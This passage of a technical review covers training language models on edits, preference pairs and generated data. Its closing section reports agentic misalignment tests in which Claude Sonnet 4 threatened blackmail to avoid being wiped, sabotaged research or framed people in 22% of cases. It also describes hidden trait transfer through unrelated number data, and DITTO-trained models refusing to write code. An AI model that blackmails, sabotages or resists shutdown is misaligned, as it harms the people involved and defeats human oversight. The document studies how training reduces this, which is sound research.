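At the start of training, r_w and r_l are both zero, so APO-zero gives the two answers equal weight and its first step points the same way as DPO's. The methods differ later in training. Suppose β is 0.1, as in the CLAIR experiments, and the log-probability has fallen by 10 nats for the preferred answer and 40 for the rejected one. Then r_w is −1 and r_l is −4. DPO gives both answers a weight of about 0.05, while APO-zero gives the preferred answer 0.20 and the rejected one 0.02, so APO-zero now mainly makes the preferred answer more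 likely again.

The anchor keeps the corrected answer likely, but it loses some of DPO's precision on edited pairs. The terms for the shared opening cancel exactly only when both answers have equal weight. With weights of 0.20 and 0.02, the first 40 lines of the program are trained with a net weight of 0.18, which amounts to weak SFT on the model's own text.

A companion loss, APO-down, σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l), lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one further. This makes sense when even the preferred answer is worse than what the model can write. APO-down worked best on the UltraFeedback pairs, where that was usually true, and made the model worse when trained on revisions. On revision pairs kept out of training, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, then drifted towards APO-down, lowering the probability of both answers.

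Displacement is therefore consistent with DPO's poor result on the June questions. But on the August questions, DPO gained 5.05 points from the same revisions, close to APO-zero's 5.95. The anchor also doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant differences, since training on fresh answers still gave poor results with APO-zero. The training curves for fresh answers and revisions looked very similar, so a developer could not have told from the probabilities which model was improving.

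### Three ways to learn from a user's edit

Using a strong model to revise drafts costs money, but an assistant's users edit its drafts for free. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse how a developer can use a record of the request x, the draft y and the text y′ that the user kept.

| Use of the edit | Training method | Main limit on the result |
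|---|---|---|
| Supervision | SFT on y′ | How far users' edits fall short of the ideal answer |
| Preference | DPO with y′ preferred to y | How well the pairs cover the differences that matter |
| Cost | RL to reduce the predicted amount of editing | How often the drafts come near the ideal, and how hard the cost is to learn |

The analysis rests on an assumption about how users edit. Let q(y′|x,y) be the probability that a user turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal model, which minimises the expected amount of editing plus a KL penalty. The assumption, called the balance equation, is

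q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x).

If the ideal model is four times as likely to write answer B as answer A, users turn A into B four times as often as they turn B into A. This relationship implies the preference model behind DPO, even though the user wrote the preferred answer and the assistant wrote the other. But it also means that every editing habit counts as a preference. If hurried users often delete a paragraph and rarely add one, the shorter answer counts as the better one.

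A second assumption is that a user always has a probability of at least γ of turning the draft into the single best answer. Each round of editing then leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the distribution of answers and the ideal. If γ is 0.25, one edit may leave three quarters of that distance. With SFT, the model learns to write what users write after one edit, so the error bound includes a term, proportional to the remaining distance, that more data can't reduce.

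DPO's bound has no such part, because a partial improvement still points in the right direction. But the number of edits it requires grows with a coefficient that is large when the recorded pairs carry little information about the answers other models might give. That number also includes the factor 1/σ′(−V)², where σ′ is the slope of σ and V limits the range of the implicit rewards. This factor is about 22,600 when V is 5, compared with 16 when V is near zero, so the bound is a poor guide to how many edits a developer should collect.

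The bound for RL assumes that the assistant's drafts include near-ideal answers often enough and that the cost is simple enough to predict from examples. It doesn't use the balance equation. Misra and colleagues left RL out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

They tested the other two on writing emails and summaries, with a language model, Qwen 3 32B, playing the user. The user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, that depended on the kind of source article. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy all the preferences that applied, and a "weak" user satisfied only a random few each time. The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20,000 edits for summaries or 10,000 for emails, and was then tested on 200 new tasks with the strong user. The table shows the average amount of editing per task, relative to the length of the assistant's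 answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

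The theory predicts that partial edits hurt SFT more than DPO. As predicted, SFT did far better on summaries with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's. But DPO's advantage over SFT with partial edits is clear only for emails. On summaries, SFT's result varied so much between runs that the gap between the two methods could be chance, and the gap disappeared when a different model played the user at test time.

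Theory doesn't explain why DPO trained on complete edits made summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. Adding the SFT loss reduced the editing from 1.08 to 0.21. This reduction would be expected if likelihood displacement caused the problem, because the SFT term keeps the corrected answer likely, but the paper doesn't report the probabilities needed to check this.

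The rule in the last row of the table tries each trained model on real tasks and shifts towards the one whose answers need the least editing. It was never the best option, but it avoided the worst failures. People might behave less consistently than a model with a fixed list of preferences, and the paper lists a study with human users as future work.

### Pairing demonstrations with the model's own samples

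Irrelevant differences do harm when the developer wants to correct one thing. Someone who wants a model to write like a particular person may want it to learn every difference. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, built a method for this called DITTO. It needs only a handful of demonstrations, and works as follows:

1. Run SFT briefly on the demonstrations.
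2. Sample new answers to the same prompts from the current model.
3. Train with DPO on pairs that combine old and new text. In 70% of them, a demonstration beats a sample from the current model. In 20%, it beats a sample from an earlier version. In the other 10%, a later version's sample beats an earlier one's.
4. Repeat from the second step.

A few demonstrations can supply any number of pairs this way, because rejected examples are always easy to produce. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on seven texts from each of 20 authors and had GPT-4 judge which outputs sounded more like the author. Averaged across comparisons with the other methods, DITTO won 71.7% of the time on emails and blog posts and 82.5% on news articles, while SFT on the same texts won 56.8% and 73.9%.

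DITTO worked better with fresh samples. Its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the researchers drew all the rejected answers at the start. The forgetting experiments had a similar problem, in that answers sampled once no longer reflected the model's output as it changed. Replacing DPO's reference model at each round gave an even lower win rate, 45.8%, perhaps because the model could then drift without limit towards a few texts.

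In a study with 16 people, each participant wrote four demonstration emails and later compared outputs without knowing their source. DITTO won 68.8% of comparisons and SFT 55.5%, while GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined won 46.9%. Participants could start from GPT-4's drafts, and their final emails had an average normalised edit distance of 0.43 from those drafts. The demonstrations still count as from-scratch examples here because the target model was Mistral, not GPT-4. The study therefore doesn't show whether corrections of Mistral's own emails would have worked better or worse.

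One of the paper's authors also labelled 500 pairs of Mistral's own samples, but DPO on those pairs worked less well than DITTO with four demonstrations. Both samples in a pair can be far from how the person writes, and then choosing between them gives the model no example of that person's style. This result comes from only one person, but it shows a limit of judging samples that edits and demonstrations don't have.

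When a loss trains a model on every difference between paired texts, the model also learns unwanted differences. Models trained with DITTO often refused to write programs, with answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by storing DITTO's changes in a separate set of weights and switching them off for general requests.

### Learning from two weak answers

A corrected draft may still be worse than what the target model usually writes, perhaps because the draft came from a smaller model or the reviser fixed only one fault out of five. SFT on such an answer will probably make the model worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training can still help, because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers rather than from the quality of either one.

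Their simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, while DPO taught it to keep adding headings until nearly every word was one. This confirms the hypothesis but also shows a risk of training on edited data, because a draft paired with its correction doesn't show where the edit should stop. If revisers regularly add one caution to a draft, DPO may teach the model to keep adding cautions.

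Preference training has more difficulty increasing the quality of a model's answers than increasing their use of headings. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

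The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose preference data consisted of answers from strong models, judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the answers with pairs from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one half its size, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Judging alone had cost about $10,000 for the original pairs.

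To see what made a pair useful, they built 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the preferred answer was as good as the target model's own, further improvement in its quality mattered little. Two datasets, which paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, made the target model worse, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. They suspect that lowering the probability of two excellent answers taught the model to avoid good behaviour, which would be a case of likelihood displacement involving high-quality answers.

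They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine α of its angle to the true direction. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference leans towards the truth whenever α_c, for the preferred teacher, exceeds α_r, for the other, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if

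(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0,

where α₀ belongs to the student and each e is the part of a model's direction that has nothing to do with the truth. The second term is the risk that the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors seldom line up, so the risk is usually small.

An edited pair is a special case, because the rejected label comes from the student itself. Setting α_r = α₀ and e_r = e₀ reduces the condition to

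α_c(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨e₀, e_c⟩ > 0.

The second term is close to zero when the reviser's errors are unrelated to the student's, so any reviser better than chance can help. That term grows when the reviser leaves the student's errors in place, and it cancels more of the benefit. In this simple model, a reviser who anchors on the draft therefore teaches the student less than one who makes different mistakes.

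Geng and colleagues suggest that having people lightly edit weak answers could be a cheap way to produce such pairs, but they didn't test it. Changing one clause may raise an answer's score by far less than 0.55 points, or by much more if the edit fixes a serious error, such as telling someone to double a dose.

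## Multiplying seeds with a generator model

Even light editing takes a person's time, so a developer with a few hundred good examples will often have a generator model write thousands more. The target model then trains mostly on the generator's text, so the origin of the seeds matters only to the extent that the generator reproduces their characteristics.

### Self-Instruct step by step

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. Each task had an instruction and one worked example, with an answer and, where needed, an input such as a sentence to classify. The generator was GPT-3 before any training in following instructions. The procedure is a loop:

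1. Draw eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six by people and two by the model. Show them to GPT-3 and have it write new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, using 31 of the seed instructions as examples.
3. Have GPT-3 write inputs and answers for each new task, again with worked examples in its prompt. For classification tasks, it writes the label first and then an input to match.
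4. Discard near-duplicates and broken examples, add the remaining tasks to the pool, and repeat.

GPT-3 wrote the label before the input because, when it wrote the input first, most of its inputs fit one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. To detect near-duplicates, the researchers used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A new instruction was added to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

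The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. The answers averaged 19 words.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these examples for two passes. On 119 unfamiliar language tasks, its ROUGE-L score against the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

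Much of GPT-3's improvement from training on its own answers, about four in ten of which were wrong, probably came from learning the format. This would fit the style hypothesis from LIMA. Before this training, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. With worked examples in its prompt, it mostly produced answers in the right format, even when they contained errors. Training on those answers without the examples in the prompt is a form of context distillation. On 252 new requests of the kind users might make, performance improved as the number of training instructions grew from the 175 seeds to about 16,000, then almost levelled off.

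### What a seed fixes in other methods

Later methods changed the source of the prompts and answers. Alpaca's developers used Self-Instruct to produce new requests but took the answers from a stronger OpenAI model, DaVinci003, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes. Wang, Kordi and colleagues compare their own method with Unnatural Instructions, which used tasks from a public research collection as seeds and a GPT-3 model already trained to follow instructions as the generator. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing instructions, often to make them harder.

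Instruction backtranslation starts from answers and generates instructions for them. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) fine-tuned a model on human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the answer. The model then wrote an instruction that each passage from a set of web pages might answer. Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so the researchers selected a better subset for training. Magpie needs no seeds, because an instruction-tuned model can write a user's request from an empty conversation and then answer it.

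| Method | Who writes the answers | What the seeds mainly fix |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The target model, before training | The format of a task and the first topics |
| Alpaca | A stronger model | The kinds of request |
| Unnatural Instructions | An instruction-tuned model | The types of task, drawn from research datasets |
| Evol-Instruct | A model | The topic, while rewriting changes the difficulty |
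| Instruction backtranslation | The authors of web pages | How an instruction relates to its answer |
| Magpie | An instruction-tuned model | Nothing, since there are no seeds |

Of these methods, only instruction backtranslation keeps human wording in the generated examples. Its web passages count as from-scratch examples, like LIMA's Stack Exchange answers.

### Whose wording the target model learns

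Suppose a pharmacist writes the from-scratch answer about painkillers, and a developer uses it as a seed. The generator writes a new question about taking extra cough syrup and answers, "It's important to follow the recommended dosage and consult a healthcare professional." The new answer has the seed's topic and cautious attitude, but not the pharmacist's "Please" or the offer of something stronger. The generator could have written the same sentence from a seed that was a minimal edit of the target model's draft.

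In some procedures, the seed's wording can affect the generated data even less. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, split generation into two steps. A teacher model reads a seed x and writes a new question, x̂ = LLM(x). It then answers that question from the question alone, ŷ = LLM(x̂), so the seed can influence the answer only through the new question.

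Replacing the seeds' answers can even help. Kessler and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 seed examples in mathematics and logic, then on the same questions with answers from a stronger model, usually GPT-4o. The new answers gave better results on all four datasets. They think the likely reasons are better formatting and fuller reasoning, so the comparison changes the answers' quality and probably their length, as well as their source.

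In a similar test, Wang, Kordi and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model answer all of Self-Instruct's generated tasks again and trained GPT-3 on the new answers. GPT-3 performed 10% better than when trained on its own answers. But so many of its own answers were wrong that the gain may have little to do with which model worded them. Training on only the correct answers from each model would have been more informative.

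A developer might pay for minimal edits to seeds to keep the training text close to what the target model would write. These results imply that if a different model then generates the rest of the dataset, every new answer will have that model's phrasing instead. When the target model is the generator, its answers are fairly close to its own writing, whoever wrote the seeds. *REFINE-AF* (2025), for instance, reused the 175 Self-Instruct seeds with Llama 2 and Mistral models, so the same human examples led to datasets in each model's own words.

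None of these studies compares edited seeds with from-scratch seeds. A direct test would give one generator both versions of the same answers, then measure how much the two sets of generated examples differ.

### What descendants inherit

Examples generated from a seed can resemble it even when they keep none of its wording. Kessler and colleagues tested whether difficult seeds lead to difficult examples. They measured difficulty by the student model's loss on its own answers, which is high when the model is uncertain. They also used a separate reward model to score the answers.

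A single seed's score was a poor predictor of its descendant's score, because the teacher could simplify, complicate or otherwise change the question. Across whole datasets, however, the median scores of the seeds and their descendants had a high rank correlation.

These two results can both be true because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose a descendant's score is 0.1 times its seed's score plus random noise, and that seed scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between a seed's score and its descendant's is then only about 0.1. But if a developer picks 1,000 seeds that score one point higher on average, the descendants' average rises by 0.1, with a standard error of only about 0.03. The developer can therefore shift a dataset's average without being able to predict individual scores well. A high rank correlation doesn't show how large that shift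 is, though, and in this example only a tenth of the seeds' extra difficulty carries over.

Choosing uncertain seeds also made training more efficient. Random selection needed between a third more data and twice as much to match the best selection method. But on Game of 24, a number puzzle, the student learned less from seeds with low reward scores than from randomly chosen seeds, even though the low-scoring seeds led to harder questions. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, which the researchers suggest explains the result.

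Generated code examples keep some features of their seeds better than others. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) wanted examples of Java methods, which are small units of a program, that crash with certain errors. Four public collections contained 3,202 bugs, but only 170 pairs of faulty and repaired methods met their criteria. They used models to generate 4,275 new pairs patterned on real ones, about 25 for each original. They tested a sample of 500 and confirmed that the repair worked in 84.2%.

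In the new pairs, the generators reproduced the faults better than they reproduced the surrounding code. They shortened originals of more than about 20 statements and included less of the incidental code found in real programs. For the most common type of error, giving the generator real examples and a target size produced methods closer in structure to real ones than giving it neither, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. A seed set with few long methods would presumably make the shortening worse, since the generator would have fewer of them to imitate.

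Descendants can also carry information about the particular bug they came from. The researchers trained classifiers to tell faulty methods from repaired ones and measured how often a classifier ranked a random faulty method as more suspicious than a random repaired one. The rate was 55% to 64% when they kept descendants of the test bugs out of the training data, but one classifier reached 83% when they allowed them in. A developer who trains a model on descendants and then tests it on their seeds will therefore overestimate how much it has learned.

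The generated pairs also reproduced a habit of the people who made the repairs, who usually added code. Always picking the longer method as the repaired one was right in 84.7% of the real pairs. Two small models trained on the generated pairs were right in 70.4% and 74.8%, and they did no better than chance on the 36 real pairs in which the repair added nothing. They had probably learned that repaired code is longer. Similarly, a model trained on preference pairs generated from a few edited seeds could learn that better text is longer, if the editors usually added text.

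#### Human openings with generated endings

A seed can also be the opening of the new text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, gave a small Qwen model the first words of human-written professional biographies and had it write the rest. They varied the length of the opening from 5 to 50 tokens.

Longer openings brought the generated endings only slightly closer to the human ones. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, had a larger effect. At low temperatures, the endings used a less varied vocabulary than the human biographies and were closer in meaning to their openings. Variety approached the human level at a temperature of 0.9 and exceeded it at 1.2, where the endings also differed more from the human ones. Showing the model three complete biographies and asking for a new one gave similar variety at 0.9, but the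 results were further from human biographies in meaning.

To test bias, the researchers had the model complete biographies from their first 30 tokens, which is more than half the length of most of the originals. They trained the model on the completed biographies, had it complete the openings again, and repeated this for five rounds. Their main measure, the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified a person's profession, rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. The bias therefore grew even though every example contained a substantial amount of human text.

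Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem, but their evidence is mixed. Perplexity improved throughout, but this was to be expected because they measured it on each round's own training data, which the model had largely written itself. A test of academic knowledge is more useful evidence. The model's score barely changed in the first round, when the gap had already widened, but fell from 42.1 to 32.1 over all five rounds. When the model wrote complete biographies from three examples, the gap first widened and then returned almost to its starting point, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. How often the model preferred stereotyped sentences showed no steady trend with either method.

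### Drafts from a base model

Generators often write similar examples, especially when they have few seeds. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) blame this on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In their method, a base model reads three seed examples and writes new ones, which vary more but contain more errors. An instruction-tuned model then corrects each one without changing its theme.

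In one of their mathematics problems, 45 pupils need buses that hold 23 each. The base model's answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils taking the school's van. The editing model added a condition that the school has no van and changed the answer to two buses. A much larger model wrote these examples, so they are not corrections of the target model's own drafts. But the division of labour is similar, because the draft provides the plan and the editing model removes the fault.

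Editing preserved the variety of the base model's drafts. On mathematics problems, the average similarity between two examples was 0.313 before editing and 0.305 after, compared with 0.421 for problems written directly by the instruction-tuned model.

The researchers used each method to generate 1,000 problems, trained Llama 3.2 1B on them, and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K.

| Who wrote the training problems | Who edited them | Accuracy |
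|---|---|---|
| No training | | 21.8% |
| People (GSM8K's training set) | Nobody | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | Nobody | 17.8% or 22.4% |
| Llama 70B, base | Nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | The same model | 25.4% |
| Llama 70B, base | Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 29.8% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama 70B, base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

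The abstract reports a 101% improvement over a baseline, from 17.8% to 35.8%. But training on the baseline data left the model worse than no training, so much of this improvement comes from the choice of baseline. Compared with the untrained model, the improvement is 64%. The paper also gives a higher score for the 17.8% baseline in another table, and using that score reduces the 101% improvement to 60%.

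Most of the gain seems to come from editing. GPT-4o's edits raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the base model wrote the drafts. Having a base model write the drafts instead of an instruction-tuned one added 5.0 points when GPT-4o edited them and 4.4 when Llama did. Both of these smaller gains favor the base model, but neither is conclusive alone, because the standard error of such a difference is around 3 points with 500 test problems.

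Adding seeds can replace the variety that a base model provides. With more seeds, the instruction-tuned model wrote more useful problems, and BARE's advantage disappeared at around 100 seeds. BARE is therefore mainly useful to developers who have only a handful of examples.

The results on other tasks are weaker. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the method raised accuracy from 49% to 58% with 8-billion-parameter generators, but with 70-billion-parameter generators it scored 54%, compared with 55% for the instruction-tuned model alone. On medical questions, when GPT-4o, the stronger model, edited the larger base model's drafts, accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, while Llama's edits raised it to 79%. Each of these tests had only 100 questions.

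### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generator can pass on more than its style and mistakes. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered what they call subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

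1. The teacher receives a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. It continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student 50 different questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

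In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5 7B.

The account of SFT as correcting the difference between the source and the model helps explain how this could happen. If the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, those changes are the difference that the student learns. Nief and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect vanished when they excluded from training the tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions.

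#### The theorem and its condition

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified version shows why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

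⟨δ, ηJᵀJδ⟩ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about, so training on numbers can move the student towards the weights of a teacher with a preference for cats, but never away from them. The shared starting point matters because without it the outputs differ for many reasons besides δ.

This argument covers one small step and gives no minimum size for the effect. It also assumes the trait is in the teacher's weights. In the cat experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so the argument applies there only by analogy.

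#### Later replications

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They trained most of their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how complex the change can be. Transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They found no transfer for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1.

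The student's standing instruction also mattered. This table shows how often students of a teacher that loved wolves mentioned wolves, at rank 32. Before training, the model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| Instruction during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no instruction | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
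| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The two highest figures are for students whose test instruction matched the one used in training. The effect was much weaker with no instruction in training or testing. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This seems right for the open models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they couldn't check whether the same explanation holds for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

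Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because otherwise the student wouldn't connect the same small changes in numbers with the same trait. It supports this by noting that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that shared weights are necessary, although sharing them may still make transfer more likely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model.

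The two sides also disagree about what carries the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning* replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept each number's frequency, and in some models much of the preference still transferred. Shuffling also preserves these frequencies, so it shouldn't destroy the effect in these models. The signal may take different forms in different models.

Students may also pick up a trait broader than a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers began to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's favourite animal or colour. The average shift grew from 0.81% with 10,000 training sequences to 5.44% with 100,000. The shift was about the same when the teacher hated the animal or colour. But in text, students named crimson as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated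 it.

A developer multiplying seeds faces the greatest risk when the generator is a version of the target model with an extra instruction or some unwanted training. Reading the generated examples won't necessarily reveal the problem, since the number lists contained no visible sign of cats. Choosing examples with an outside judge may not avoid it either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method that selects existing preference data that agrees with a prompted teacher, without generating new data. A biased judge could presumably influence filtered samples in the same way, even if the target model wrote them all.

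### Choosing a generator

A developer can test generators before producing a whole dataset. Eslamloo and Roy compared candidate generators by how closely the structure of their code matched that of the real examples. This comparison only checks the features someone thought to measure, so it would miss a hidden trait. Training small models on a sample from each generator takes more compute but measures what the target model learns.

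Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, did this for a value, compassion towards animals. Using the same templates, three models each wrote 1,000 documents, such as reports and policy memos, that presented concern for animals as normal and beneficial. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate foxes from a park. A model judged the answers.

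| Generator | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini did best because Google trained it for a broad range of tasks, while the other two were optimised for speed or reasoning. However, the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model trained on Gemini's documents may write more like Gemini, and the judge may score that style higher even if the answers show no more compassion.

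The reported p-values, 0.0009 for the gap with Claude and 0.0002 for the gap with Grok, don't account for possible bias in the judge. They also don't account for chance differences between training runs, because the researchers trained only one model on each generator's documents. Having a fourth company's model judge the existing answers would be an easy way to check for the judge's bias. Checking for chance differences would require training several models on each set of documents.

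## Examples meant to teach values

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents discuss compassion as a topic. Developers can also train a model on answers that put a value into practice, whether or not the answers give reasons. A model trained to turn down a bribe might learn why bribery is wrong, or it might learn only to say no in situations like the example.

### Good behaviour as a weak lesson

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop agentic misalignment, in which a model that can act through tools does something harmful to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. In one fictional test, the model reads a company's email and learns that the man due to wipe the model is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Across three tests, which offered the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of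 the time.

As a first remedy, they generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, sampled the model's responses, and used a judge model to discard those that chose the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering by the scores of Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because its scores were unreliable in such situations.

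A filter changes little when most samples pass. If Sonnet 4 behaved well in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, its filtered samples would be only 0.25 nats from its ordinary output (−log Z, with Z = 0.78). Most transcripts would show the same behavior and reasoning the model would have produced without the filter.

The researchers got much better results with context distillation, though they still discarded bad behaviour. The best of several added instructions lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens brought it down to about 1%. Cutting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

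That instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. In one resulting transcript, the model had a chance to falsify performance data. It listed its ethical obligations, beginning by saying it was "explicitly opposed to deception", which closely follows the instruction. Once the instruction is removed, the statement reads as the model's description of itself. In a transcript sampled without any instruction, a model that assessed damaged boats also refused to sabotage a rival system, but it wrote mostly about its goals and gave the ethical objection one sentence.

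The researchers also used an instruction in the opposite role, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals while training it on highly aligned responses. This lowered the misalignment rate further. The result fits the account of SFT as correcting the difference between source and model, since the instruction made good behaviour less likely and so widened the difference that training corrected.

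In a shorter account of the same work, Kutasov and colleagues say that rewriting the responses caused the fall to 3%, which would make the responses edited examples. The longer account attributes the fall to the added instructions and includes their wording, so it is probably more accurate.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios so close to the tests carries a risk. The rate can fall because the model has learned to recognise the tests, and in fact this training didn't reduce misalignment in a separate automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. They produced it in six steps:

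1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
5. Sample a response under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
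6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to agree with that section as closely as possible.

In a transcript the researchers chose at random, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The answer gives no number, on the grounds that the decision should involve the operations teams, the company's leaders and possibly regulators. It then suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers.

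| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Filtered samples, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Samples under the best instruction, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Samples under an instruction, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

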